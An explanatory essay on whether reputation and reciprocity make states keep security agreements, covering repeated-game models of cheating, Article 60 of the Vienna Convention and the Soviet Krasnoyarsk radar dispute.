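# Reputation and reciprocity as reasons for states to keep security agreements

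## How reputation and reciprocity are supposed to make states comply

Reputation and reciprocity are the two main reasons rational-choice theorists give for states keeping agreements that nobody can force them to keep. Reciprocity means complying while a partner complies and answering its breach with a matching breach of the same agreement. A state's reputation for compliance is what other states believe, based on its past conduct, about how reliably it will keep its agreements. A state that breaks a treaty therefore risks losing its partner's compliance and making other governments warier of dealing with it. Many of the theory's standard examples come from trade and the environment. Arms control is a harder case because cheating may bring large gains and be easy to hide. Researchers now ask whether reputation and reciprocity could hold states to limits on advanced AI.

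In this literature, compliance means behaving as an agreement requires, whatever the motive. A state that never wanted the forbidden weapon complies as fully as one that wanted it and held back. Defection means breaking the agreement's terms, openly or in secret, while others keep them.

### Treaties without an enforcer

If a builder breaks a contract, the customer can sue, and court officers can seize the builder's property. States can also go to court, but the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. If the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each hold a veto and can block action against themselves. Forcing one of these powers to comply would mean war, perhaps nuclear war, which would be far worse than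 most treaty violations.

A treaty between great powers has to be self-enforcing. Year after year, each party must find that it is better off keeping the agreement than breaking it, given how the others will respond.

Rational-choice theorists base their models on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that states pursue their own interests and attach no value to obeying the law as such. Many international lawyers reject this, holding that governments come to feel bound by rules they have accepted and that compliance is normal. The assumption is still useful for security agreements because, if even selfish states comply, a treaty does not depend on a rival's goodwill, which is what a defence ministry is least willing to count on.

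### The three Rs

The fullest version of the theory is in *How International Law Works* (2008), by the American law professor Andrew Guzman. In *The rational enforcement of international law*, Thompson (2009) describes the theory as resting on reciprocity, retaliation and reputation, the "three Rs".

Reciprocity is the simplest reason to comply. Guzman (2006) writes in *The Promise of International Law* that states accept burdensome obligations only as long as their treaty partners do the same. Suppose two rivals agree to hold no more than a thousand missiles each. If one exceeds the limit, the other will too. This threat is believable because the second state loses nothing by carrying it out. It was limiting its own missiles in exchange for the first state's restraint, which it no longer gets.

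Thompson reports that Guzman himself identifies limits to reciprocity. It works badly when states cannot exclude a violator from the benefits, as with clean air. It also fails when a matching breach would make no sense. For example, a government cannot credibly threaten to mistreat its own citizens because another government mistreats its own.

Retaliation is punishment that goes beyond ceasing to perform the same obligation, such as trade sanctions or military action. It also hurts the punisher, so the violator has reason to doubt that it will come. Thompson models this problem as a "sanctioners' dilemma". A state considering sanctions weighs the harm from the violation against the material losses it would suffer by imposing them, plus any political harm if third countries regard the sanctions as bullying. Suppose the violation does the victim 5 units of harm, imposing sanctions would do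 it 3, and a diplomatic backlash would add 4. The victim will impose sanctions if it expects support, because 3 is less than 5, but not if it expects opposition, because 7 is more than 5. Even when the victim is willing to impose sanctions, they deter only if they would hurt the violator more than compliance does.

Thompson draws fairly hopeful conclusions from this. Powerful states often have so much at stake in a rule that they will bear the losses of defending it alone, and international institutions can make enforcement less politically damaging by certifying that a violation took place. But the material losses are likely to be greatest when the violator is a great power that can impose sanctions in return. Retaliation is therefore an uncertain support for the treaties that matter most here.

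Reputation has an advantage over retaliation because it punishes the violator without harming the states that do the punishing. Other governments trust the violator less, so they ask for more safeguards, offer less, or stay away. They don't need to coordinate, because each is protecting itself and the violator suffers the combined effect.

Keeping a promise is informative about a state only when the state would have gained by breaking it. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, starts from a problem with the simplest model, in which states build a good reputation by keeping treaties. Under that model, Iceland and Lesotho could both improve their reputations by promising not to invade each other, but keeping that promise would impress no one because neither wanted to invade.

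Guzman therefore treats a reputation as a belief about how much temptation a state will resist. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to resist larger temptations than a state with a bad one. A state's reputation improves when it resists a temptation they expected it to give in to, and worsens when it gives in to one they expected it to resist. A breach that everyone expected leaves its reputation unchanged. Guzman's example is a country in civil war that fails to carry out an environmental treaty because its officials cannot safely reach the sites. Other states learn nothing from the failure about how the country will behave in peacetime.

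Some argue that states gain reputation even from promises that are easy to keep. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris, noted that most members of the court run little risk of prosecution because they send no armies abroad. It argued that they still gain standing by joining, while the United States loses standing by staying out. That may well be right about a state's general reputation, but it is a weaker argument about reliability, because a government deciding whether to trust a partner with its security wants to know what the partner did when a promise became hard to keep.

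The legal form of a promise also affects what a state puts at risk. In *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman asks why states use formal treaties, which often have to pass through slow domestic procedures, when they could signal how serious they are by printing agreements on red, yellow or green paper. Guzman answers that a customary rule, binding on all states, requires them to obey treaties. A state that breaks a treaty therefore shows that it is willing to ignore that rule as well as the particular promise. Because a treaty puts more at risk, the promise is more credible.

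A reputation for compliance is different from a reputation for resolve, which is what others believe about a state's willingness to fight or stand firm. The two can conflict, because a government may break a treaty to look tough.

### The arithmetic of cheating

Game theorists usually study self-enforcing agreements with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both cheat than if neither does. Suppose two states each choose, in every period, whether to comply with an arms agreement or cheat on it. If both comply, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

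If the states play the game only once, both cheat. Cheating yields 5 instead of 3 against a partner that complies, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner that cheats. Each state therefore gets 1, although both could have gotten 3 by complying.

When states interact repeatedly, a state that cheats today can lose future cooperation. Suppose each state complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then never cooperates again. Whether this threat is enough to deter cheating also depends on the discount factor and the detection lag. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit one period from now is worth today. At δ = 0.8, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 8 today. The detection lag, k, is the number of periods between the start of a breach and the moment the other state is sure of it and responds.

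A state that complies for ever receives 3 in every period, a stream whose present value is

3 / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats receives 5 for each of the k periods before its partner responds, and 1 in every period after that. The present value of this stream is

[5(1 − δ^k) + 1·δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first expression is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, which rearranges to

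δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is how much more a state gains in each period by cheating undetected than it would by cooperating honestly. The denominator is how far the cheat's payoff falls on discovery, from 5 to 1.

If the victim responds after one period, the condition is δ ≥ 0.5, so even a rather impatient government, one that values next year's benefits at half of this year's, will keep the agreement. If the response takes four periods, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. The treaty's benefits are the same in both cases, but with the slower response the cheat enjoys its advantage for longer and is punished later. In theory, inspections and satellites help by shortening the lag between cheating and response, which allows less patient governments to keep the agreement.

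That result depends on several assumptions. Both states must expect the relationship to continue, with no known final round. If they knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to comply in it, so neither would have a reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the start. Every violation must also eventually be detected, and the punishment must last.

Governments have reasons to avoid permanent punishment. The victim also loses 2 per period, so after a breach both sides would gain by forgiving it and starting again. A false alarm would also destroy an agreement that both wanted to keep. But shortening the punishment quickly weakens deterrence. With a lag of one period, one period of mutual cheating before cooperation resumes would deter only a state with δ = 1, which does not discount the future at all. Two periods of punishment require δ to be at least about 0.62,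 compared with 0.5 for permanent punishment.

### Adding reputation

So far the cheating state has lost only the agreement it broke. Let C be the value, at the moment of discovery, of all the cooperation with other partners that it also loses, meaning the treaties it can no longer get or can get only on worse terms.

Take δ = 0.8 and k = 4. Since 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.41, short of the 0.5 required, reciprocity alone fails. Cheating brings an extra 2 in each of four periods, worth 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + 1.02, or about 5.9 today. From the fifth period on, the cheat loses 2 per period for ever, which is worth about 4.1 today. The reputational loss also arrives four periods late, so it weighs only 0.41C in the decision. The state complies if

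4.1 + 0.41C > 5.9,

which means that C must exceed about 4.4. That is roughly what both states gain from a little over two periods of mutual compliance, as against mutual cheating. It does not seem an outlandish sum for a country with many treaties still to negotiate.

The required loss climbs steeply, however, as detection slows. These are the figures for δ = 0.8:

| Detection lag (periods) | Gain before discovery | Loss from ended cooperation | Reputational loss C needed |
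|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | none |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.1 | none |
| 4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 18.1 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 39.6 |

If cheating is detected within three periods, reciprocity alone is enough to make states comply. Doubling the detection lag from four periods to eight multiplies the reputational loss needed to deter cheating by nine, because a longer lag raises the profit from cheating and makes the later penalties count for less. Reputation is therefore a poor substitute for detection, and other governments cannot think less of a state for a breach they have not discovered.

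The stakes matter just as much. If every payoff in the agreement were ten times larger, as might happen if the subject were nuclear missiles instead of fishing quotas, the profit from cheating would be 59, the loss from ended cooperation would be 41, and C would have to exceed about 44. But C consists of business with other partners on other subjects, which does not grow tenfold because this treaty is more important. Losing that business could therefore be more than enough to deter cheating on fishing quotas but have little effect on a decision about nuclear missiles.

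Unlike reputation, reciprocity does not lose force when all the stakes rise together. The 0.5 in the condition δ^k ≥ 0.5 is a ratio of payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten leaves it unchanged, because the cooperation a cheat stands to lose grows in step with the temptation. In the gravest matters, compliance therefore has to depend mostly on reciprocity. Reciprocity can sustain it only while the temptation and the value of the agreement grow together. If only the prize for cheating increases, from 5 to 6, the C required at a lag of four periods rises from 4.4 to 11.6.

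Guzman concedes that reputation "acts at the margin" and that other forces can swamp it, more often in national security than in trade. According to Thompson, Guzman's 2008 book also lists important security interests among the high-stakes matters in which the rewards of violation tend to outweigh reputational concerns. The book also describes reputation as a weak constraint on aggressive states that expect little use for credible promises, and on pariah states whose reputations are already so bad that another breach hardly damages them.

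Guzman's own model suggests that at very high stakes, C may shrink as the temptation to breach grows. Observers revise their opinion of a state only when its conduct surprises them. If the temptation is so strong that they expect any government to give in, they will learn little from the breach and penalize the state little for it. A state that broke a treaty to survive might find its other partners quite willing to keep dealing with it.

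### How large is the loss?

The chief sceptics within the rational-choice camp are Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, law professors at Harvard and Chicago. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they assume, as Guzman does, that states are selfish, but conclude that law can do much less than he thinks. They accept that fear of retaliation or some loss of reputation can sustain cooperation under a treaty between two states, but doubt that treaties can solve genuine collective problems among many states. They argue that enforcing such a treaty by punishment would require every party to punish every violator, then every party that failed to punish a violator, and so on without end.

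Guzman answers that Goldsmith and Posner reach their conclusion by leaving out reciprocity and reputation. They use "retaliation" for both costly punishment and reciprocal non-performance, then show that costly punishment is hard to organise among many states, and they set reputation aside. This removes every link between a state's conduct today and later consequences, leaving a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is impossible from the start. But reciprocity can work inside a large treaty. Under World Trade Organization rules, for example, if a country raises emergency tariffs without compensating the exporting countries it hurts, they may withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own.

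Guzman answers Goldsmith and Posner's reasons for discounting reputation. They observe that a state may have separate reputations in separate fields, such as a good one in trade and a bad one on the environment. Guzman replies that it will still protect whichever of them it values. They also point out that governments care about other kinds of reputation, some of which conflict with a reputation for keeping the law. Guzman agrees, but says the same is true of every influence on a decision and is no reason to ignore one of them. They object that changing circumstances make treaties obsolete. Guzman answers that breaking an obsolete treaty does not hurt a state's reputation, because nobody expected compliance, and that this does not weaken reputation's effect on other treaties. Finally, they question why states comply with some treaties more than others if every breach damages a state's reputation.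 Guzman replies that the temptation to breach varies, so the same reputational loss will be enough to secure compliance with one treaty but not another.

These replies show that C is greater than zero, but not that it is large. In the example above, the state breaches whether C is 3 or zero. Thompson similarly complains that a theory in which reputation puts "a thumb on the scale", in Guzman's phrase, ends up close to the scepticism it was meant to refute. The sceptics have not changed their position. In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Posner and Goldsmith (2021) maintain that their book has aged well and that the idealistic view they attacked in it cannot explain the present turmoil in international politics.

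The two camps disagree less about an arms treaty between two great powers than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think such a treaty can hold, and both would look first at how the other side would respond to a breach. Their disagreement over reputation matters more when an agreement has many members, or when the victim of a breach has no good way to respond in kind.

Rachel Brewster (2009) makes a more damaging criticism in *The limits of reputation on compliance*. She argues that Guzman's theory cannot be proved wrong because it gives no way, even in principle, to measure the reputational cost of a breach. Her example is the George W. Bush administration's decision in 2002 to raise tariffs on imported steel, in violation of world trade rules. One analyst could call the cost enormous, because the breach showed that the United States was ready to break any agreement, on trade, security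 or human rights, for many administrations to come. Another could call it trivial, because the breach showed only how that administration behaved in a few politically sensitive industries. Guzman's theory is compatible with both accounts. Reputation then becomes what Brewster calls an "error term", the part of a statistical model that absorbs whatever the model fails to explain.

If the state in the example keeps its agreement, a believer in the theory can say that C must have been above 4.4, and if it cheats, that C must have been below. Because the theory can explain either outcome, neither tests it. A fair test would have to estimate C beforehand, or infer it afterwards from deals that other governments refused, delayed or added new conditions to because of the breach.

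Brewster has two further reasons for thinking that a damaged reputation hurts a violator less than Guzman supposes. First, governments decide whether to comply, and they rarely look as far ahead as the long-lived "state" in the models. Second, excluding a violator from future agreements may harm the states that exclude it. A climate treaty needs the large polluters as members, and excluding a country that cheats on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would release it from the obligations its neighbours want it to keep. In such cases the other members may prefer to coax the violator back into compliance, and a state that foresees this has less to fear from breaking an agreement.

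Brewster accepts that reputation has some effect, and the criticism does not rule it out as an explanation. But anyone who credits reputation with a treaty's survival has to show what the state would have lost, with whom, and that the people deciding knew it. Reciprocity is easier to check, since a matching response usually leaves a public record, such as an announcement, a date, or a duty no longer performed.

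### Reciprocity in the law of treaties: Article 60

Reciprocity also has a legal form. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on making, keeping and ending treaties. It came into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States is not a party, but the International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the convention's rules on ending a treaty because of a breach largely restated existing customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

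Article 60 sets out what a state may do when another commits a material breach of a treaty. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Secretly deploying a class of missile that the treaty was made to ban would qualify, but a late report or a miscounted launcher normally would not.

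Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. Suspension lets the injured state stop performing its treaty duties for a time without leaving the treaty, so it can resume them later. The lawful response can be wider than the breach, because the injured state may suspend the whole treaty over the violation of one essential provision. But Article 60 covers only the performance of the treaty itself. It gives no right to impose sanctions or seize assets, which are forms of retaliation governed by other rules.

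The victim also has to act, because a breach does not end a treaty automatically. Under the convention's ordinary procedure, a state must notify the other parties and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. In the repeated game, this legal requirement adds slightly to the delay caused by the detection lag.

Responding to a violation is harder when a treaty has many parties, because the response may also hurt members who have done nothing wrong. Under Article 60, the other parties may, by unanimous agreement, suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may act without the rest, but it may only suspend the treaty, and only between itself and the violator. This second power suits a treaty that works like a set of two-sided bargains. For example, if one of thirty countries in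 a treaty waiving visas for diplomats starts requiring them from its neighbour's diplomats, the neighbour can do the same to that country's diplomats and still admit everyone else's without visas.

Disarmament does not divide up in this way. If three rivals, A, B and C, have all given up a certain missile and B secretly builds a hundred, A cannot rearm against B and stay disarmed towards C, because a missile built to deter one can also strike the other. The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind when they wrote a special rule for such agreements. If a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance, any party other than the violator may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. It need not wait for unanimity or prove that the breach harmed it more than others. Once A has suspended the treaty, C may well do the same, so one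 state's cheating can lead all the others to lawfully abandon their restraint. That prospect may deter B, but innocent members would bear much of the punishment.

States can replace these rules with their own, because Article 60 does not override a treaty's provisions on breach. Many arms control treaties also contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice, without proving a material breach.

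The rights to suspend or terminate a treaty after a breach do not apply to provisions protecting the human person in humanitarian treaties, especially those that forbid reprisals against the people the treaties protect. If one army kills its prisoners, the other still has no legal right to kill the prisoners it holds. A matching breach would harm people who did not commit the first one, and the drafters would not let those people's safety depend on their own government's conduct.

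## Whether a breach in one area spoils a state's name in others: the Krasnoyarsk radar

How much reputation a violator stands to lose depends on how far the damage from a breach spreads. If a state that cheats on an arms treaty also becomes a less trusted partner in trade, finance and fisheries, the breach harms part of its dealings with almost every other state. If only similar arms treaties suffer, the loss is much smaller. Many writers on international law have assumed that a state has a single reputation, which any breach will damage. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue instead that most states have segmented reputations, meaning separate ones for different issue areas or treaties, so a breach in one need not harm the others.

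### Why one state has several reputations

A state often keeps some treaties much better than others, which is hard to explain if it has only one reputation. If reliability came from national character, a state would be about equally reliable in every field. If its government instead chose how careful to be in each field, its partners would notice and judge it field by field.

Downs and Jones attribute the differences to changes in the burden of complying. A government keeps an agreement while the benefit outweighs the burden, and breaks it when a shock makes the burden too great. They take the usual causes of violations from the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes: unclear treaty language, a government's limited capacity to do what it promised, and social, economic or political changes that the negotiators did not foresee. These affect some treaties far more than others. The United States,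 with its size and heavy border traffic, finds the convention on trade in endangered species much harder to enforce than Switzerland does.

It follows that when a state breaks an agreement, its partners should trust it less only in agreements whose costs change for the same or similar reasons and that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

Suppose a state gains 3 a year from a fishing treaty and 8 from a customs treaty, and a recession raises the cost of complying with each to 5. The state breaks the fishing treaty, because complying now costs more than the treaty is worth, but keeps the customs treaty. Its customs partners learn that a recession can push the cost above 3, but they have no evidence that it ever reaches 8. Its partners in a nuclear testing treaty, from which it also gains 3, learn nothing, because recessions do not change the cost of keeping that treaty. If the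 state had broken the customs treaty, its fishing partners would have had good reason to worry, since a cost that outweighs a benefit of 8 also outweighs a benefit of 3.

The same reasoning helps explain why few treaties carry penalties harsh enough to prevent every breach. Governments expect to have bad years themselves, when keeping a treaty is hard. For example, many members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, did not want strict enforcement because they expected to need temporary tariffs when unemployment rose.

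Downs and Jones note that, when they were writing, the United States had paid its bills to NATO but was behind on its dues to the United Nations. Officials at each organisation knew about both records but based their plans on the one that affected them. Similarly, the United States and its European allies fought together against Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade.

New states and new regimes are an exception. They have no separate records in different areas yet, so others infer more from a single breach, and cautious partners will try them out on minor agreements first. The theory also implies that reputation protects small states less than powerful ones, although small states need the protection more. When a great power breaks its word to a minor partner, its major partners can assume that it values them more, but its other minor partners cannot.

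Security agreements are still linked to other agreements, however. Downs and Jones expect reputation to support compliance most in trade and security, because a recession or a security crisis makes many agreements harder to keep at once.

### Distrust or pressure

States sometimes punish a breach in one area by withholding cooperation in another, which seems to contradict the theory. Downs and Jones reply that most of these punishments are linkage penalties, which states impose in one area to force a change in another. They can do this without believing that the violator has become less reliable in the area where they punish it. Western governments, for example, imposed sanctions on South Africa over apartheid, although no treaty was at issue and nobody had concluded that South African firms would stop honouring contracts.

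To tell distrust from a linkage penalty, they suggest looking at where a state reduces cooperation with a violator. A state acting out of distrust does so defensively, where it would suffer most from another breach, while a state imposing a linkage penalty does so offensively, where the loss will hurt the violator most. By this test, American threats to keep China out of the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record were linkage penalties. The United States made no similar threats about environmental or arms agreements, and most other countries made no threats at all.

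The difference matters to a state tempted to cheat. A linkage penalty is a form of retaliation, so unlike distrust, it comes only if some government is willing to impose it despite what that government would lose by doing so. If most damage outside the broken treaty comes from linkage penalties, a state has much less to fear from cheating on a partner that cannot or will not impose one.

### The radar in Siberia

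The 1980s dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is useful for separating the two because, while the breach continued, the United States signed one arms treaty but refused to conclude another.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. Such a defence would need large radars, which take years to build, so the treaty restricted where each side could put them. Nitze and Timbie quote the rule in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*. Each side could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". In effect, the rule shortened the detection lag, because a forbidden radar would reveal preparations for a nationwide defence years before the defence could work.

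*Soviet SALT Cheating*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, reported in August 1983 that an American satellite had photographed a huge radar under construction deep inside the Soviet Union. It stood near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's archive, the site was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and the radar faced north-east rather than towards that border. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed anywhere.

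American officials raised the radar with Moscow through diplomatic channels, but the Soviets kept building it. In a message to Congress in January 1984, published by the Reagan Library (1984), President Ronald Reagan reported that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. He listed six other suspected or confirmed breaches, on matters from biological weapons to nuclear tests, and wrote that Soviet noncompliance gave Americans more reason to doubt that Moscow would be a dependable negotiating partner. A fact sheet added that known violations led Americans to suspect others they had not found. These statements are consistent with a damaged reputation for compliance, but because the list contained seven complaints, it is impossible to say how much of the damage came from the radar.

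The distrust did not stop the United States from negotiating. In the same message, it promised to keep its own obligations and continue seeking new agreements. Arms talks opened in Geneva in 1985, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported that verification was near the top of the list of obstacles.

US officials became more certain of the breach. In May 1987 the House of Representatives voted 416 to 0 for a resolution recognising the radar as a violation. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* of 2 December, Reagan (1987) confirmed that finding, added a new one about radars at Gomel, and warned that there could be no confidence in agreements if a country "can pick and choose which provisions" it will obey. Six days later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles.

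Reagan would hardly have signed the INF Treaty if the radar had ruined the Soviet Union's reputation in arms control generally. The Senate was also disinclined to link the treaty to the radar. In May 1988 it voted 85 to 11 to set aside an amendment that would have postponed the INF Treaty until the president certified Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty, according to *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 566* (1988) in Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

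Distrust may still have affected the treaty's terms. The INF Treaty provided for data exchanges, on-site inspections and resident inspectors at a missile plant in each country, which the Reagan Library (1988) describes as the strictest verification in the history of arms control. But Reagan had insisted on effective verification since the talks began in 1981, two years before the radar came to light. The negotiations on chemical weapons provide clearer evidence of a changed belief. Reagan said in his 1987 report that the Soviet record of noncompliance gave verification "unprecedented importance" in any ban. Washington was asking for more protection in the area where it feared the next breach, as Downs and Jones would expect of a state that distrusts its partner.

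### The refusal to sign strategic cuts

On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, as Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586* (1988) records. The same day, Reagan signed a directive that took a much harder line on the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which aimed to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Under the directive, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the coming Moscow summit summarises, the United States would sign no strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union dismantled or destroyed the Krasnoyarsk radar.

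The United States accepted one Soviet promise and refused another, which a general loss of trust cannot easily explain. The refusal looks more like a linkage penalty, and the internal records mostly support that reading. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record Reagan's advisers discussing on 6 July 1988 whether to declare the radar a material breach. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, said the aim was to get the radar taken down. William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, thought threatening to declare a material breach would provide "some leverage". Max Kampelman, another adviser, described the refusal to conclude START as a response to the violation. Nobody in the declassified text argued that the Soviet Union would cheat on START because it had cheated on the ABM Treaty.

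The advisers also had reasons not to respond to the breach by suspending the ABM Treaty. Suspension would have freed both countries to build defences, and Whitehead warned that the Soviet Union was better placed to do so quickly. Kampelman expected most of Congress and the allies to object. Withholding START let the administration respond without giving up the ABM Treaty, which most of the advisers wanted to keep.

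The refusal had a defensive purpose as well. In late 1988 the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, sent the White House a Pentagon report on possible responses (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant*). The report called the refusal a "first, and essential, response" and said that any response should aim to persuade Moscow to dismantle the radar. It also warned that a Soviet nationwide defence would undermine American forces limited by START more than existing ones. A defence that could stop 1,000 warheads would stop a tenth of an attack by 10,000 but a fifth of an attack by 5,000. Cutting American missiles was therefore riskier while the Soviet Union might be preparing a defence, even if it kept every promise in START.

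Where the United States cut back cooperation does not clearly show its motive in this case. START was the agreement in which it had most to fear from further Soviet cheating on missile defence, but Gorbachev also badly wanted the agreement. The United States would therefore have withheld it whether it was trying to protect itself or to put pressure on the Soviet Union.

The timing makes coercion the more likely main purpose. Washington had doubted Soviet reliability since at least 1984, but by mid-1988 START had become useful leverage. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* told Reagan before the July meeting that the Soviets had hinted they might dismantle the radar as part of a new strategic treaty. The immediate military danger had not grown, since construction had slowed or stopped after Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October 1987, and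 the CIA thought the radar was three to four years from operating.

The United States held firm in its demands through the ABM Treaty review in Geneva in August 1988. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov admitted privately over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place and offered to remove all but its space-tracking functions. The U.S. government replied in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that even a complete halt in construction would not be enough. In September Nitze and Timbie proposed terms under which the Soviets would destroy both antennas and their buildings but could keep the power supply and support structures. The two men wanted to restore the years of warning that the treaty's negotiators had counted on, so the demand was partly a practical safeguard.

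A year later, in September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, that the Soviet Union would remove the station without conditions. In October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Demolition began in the spring of 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) described it as a bid to clear the way for a strategic arms treaty. Bush and Gorbachev signed that treaty, START, in July 1991.

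About sixteen months passed between Reagan's directive and Gorbachev's letter. The penalty probably helped, since Gorbachev wanted a strategic treaty and the radar was blocking it. But Soviet foreign policy was changing for other reasons too. In the same speech, Shevardnadze called the invasion of Afghanistan an error, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted.

### What the breach revealed

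Downs and Jones argue that what partners should learn from a breach depends on its cause, and in 1988 the Americans disagreed about the cause. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan that the radar was probably meant to direct interceptors, partly because its inland location reduced warning time by at least six minutes. At the July meeting, CIA director William Webster gave a less alarming explanation. He said the Soviets had a gap in their early-warning coverage, and the land at the edge of the country, where the radar should have been built, was wasteland.

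Later evidence favours Webster. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. They wrote that building at a legal site, such as one near Norilsk in the far north, would have meant working in brutal weather with no supporting infrastructure. The defence minister and the general staff chose Krasnoyarsk mainly to save money, and prepared the space-tracking story as cover.

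A partner who knew all this would have had little reason to expect cheating on missile cuts, because the difficulty of building in the Arctic does not make it harder to scrap missiles. The second condition, however, gives a reason to expect cheating on other agreements. Soviet leaders valued the ABM Treaty highly, and if they would risk it to save on construction costs, they might risk agreements they valued less for similar savings.

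The cover story was arguably stronger evidence of Soviet unreliability than the radar itself. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty, yet the government kept defending the radar in public for almost three more years. High building costs affect few agreements, but a willingness to lie about a violation could affect any agreement that depends on a government's own reports. Downs and Jones's two conditions cover why states break agreements, but not what they say afterwards.

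### Ripples and threats

Guzman believes the damage spreads further. As Brewster reports, he compares the effect of a breach to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker with distance. A state that breaks one promise may care less about the future than others had thought. In the repeated game, this would mean a lower discount factor, which makes cheating more attractive in every agreement.

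Brewster replies that some breaches should make a state more trustworthy in other areas. A newly elected Green government may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, but other countries should expect it to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. The breach shows what the government wants, and need not mean that it is impatient or has no respect for law. A breach therefore causes the wider harm Guzman describes only if observers read it as a sign of general unreliability. Reagan did read the Soviet violations that way in his 1984 message, but this did not prevent a major new agreement, the INF Treaty.

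Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that both sides of this debate focus on the wrong kind of damage. When a state breaks a security agreement, others may conclude that it is dangerous as well as unreliable. They may then form alliances against it, build more weapons, or withhold informal help such as military bases and votes at the United Nations. These losses can far exceed the value of future treaties. The law matters because it sets a limit in advance. A breach draws attention to an act that might otherwise seem routine, suggests that the state rejects limits it had accepted, and gives worried governments a shared signal to respond to.

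This argument is hard to test because the weapons that treaties ban would usually be threatening even without a ban. The Krasnoyarsk radar, however, can be compared with legal ones. According to the Pentagon report, the Soviet Union had eight other new radars of the same general type outside Moscow, all legal, and every American intelligence agency thought that these radars could technically support a nationwide defence. Only the illegal one held up START. Its illegality clearly affected how Washington responded, but the comparison is imperfect because the location that made the radar illegal also closed a gap in Soviet coverage.

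There is less sign of the heavy military consequences that Blandford predicts, as the breach did not cause much American rearmament. The Pentagon's options included deploying 50 more Minuteman missiles and keeping bombers due for retirement, but Carlucci told the White House that all the options had limited military value and that new money was unlikely. The Christian Science Monitor noted that the radar had strengthened the case for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, but Reagan had announced it in March 1983, before the radar became public.

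### How to tell distrust from a penalty

One way to tell a linkage penalty from distrust is to look at what happens after the violator corrects the breach. A linkage penalty should end, because it has achieved its purpose. Distrust should fade more slowly, because a state that complies only under pressure has not shown that it would comply without it. Washington stopped withholding START over the radar once the Soviets agreed to remove it, which fits a linkage penalty. But an unusually frank confession might also restore some trust, so a quick recovery does not rule out distrust as the original cause.

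The behaviour of countries outside the dispute would be better evidence, because they are not trying to get the radar removed and have no reason to accept a loss to punish the violator. If they also began asking the violator for stricter terms in areas unrelated to missile defence, Guzman's ripples would be the better explanation. Downs and Jones say that examples of a breach in one area harming a state's reputation in every other are "virtually nonexistent" in the literature. That counts against the idea that a state has a single reputation across all areas, but researchers could easily miss weaker ripples unless they looked for small changes in terms.

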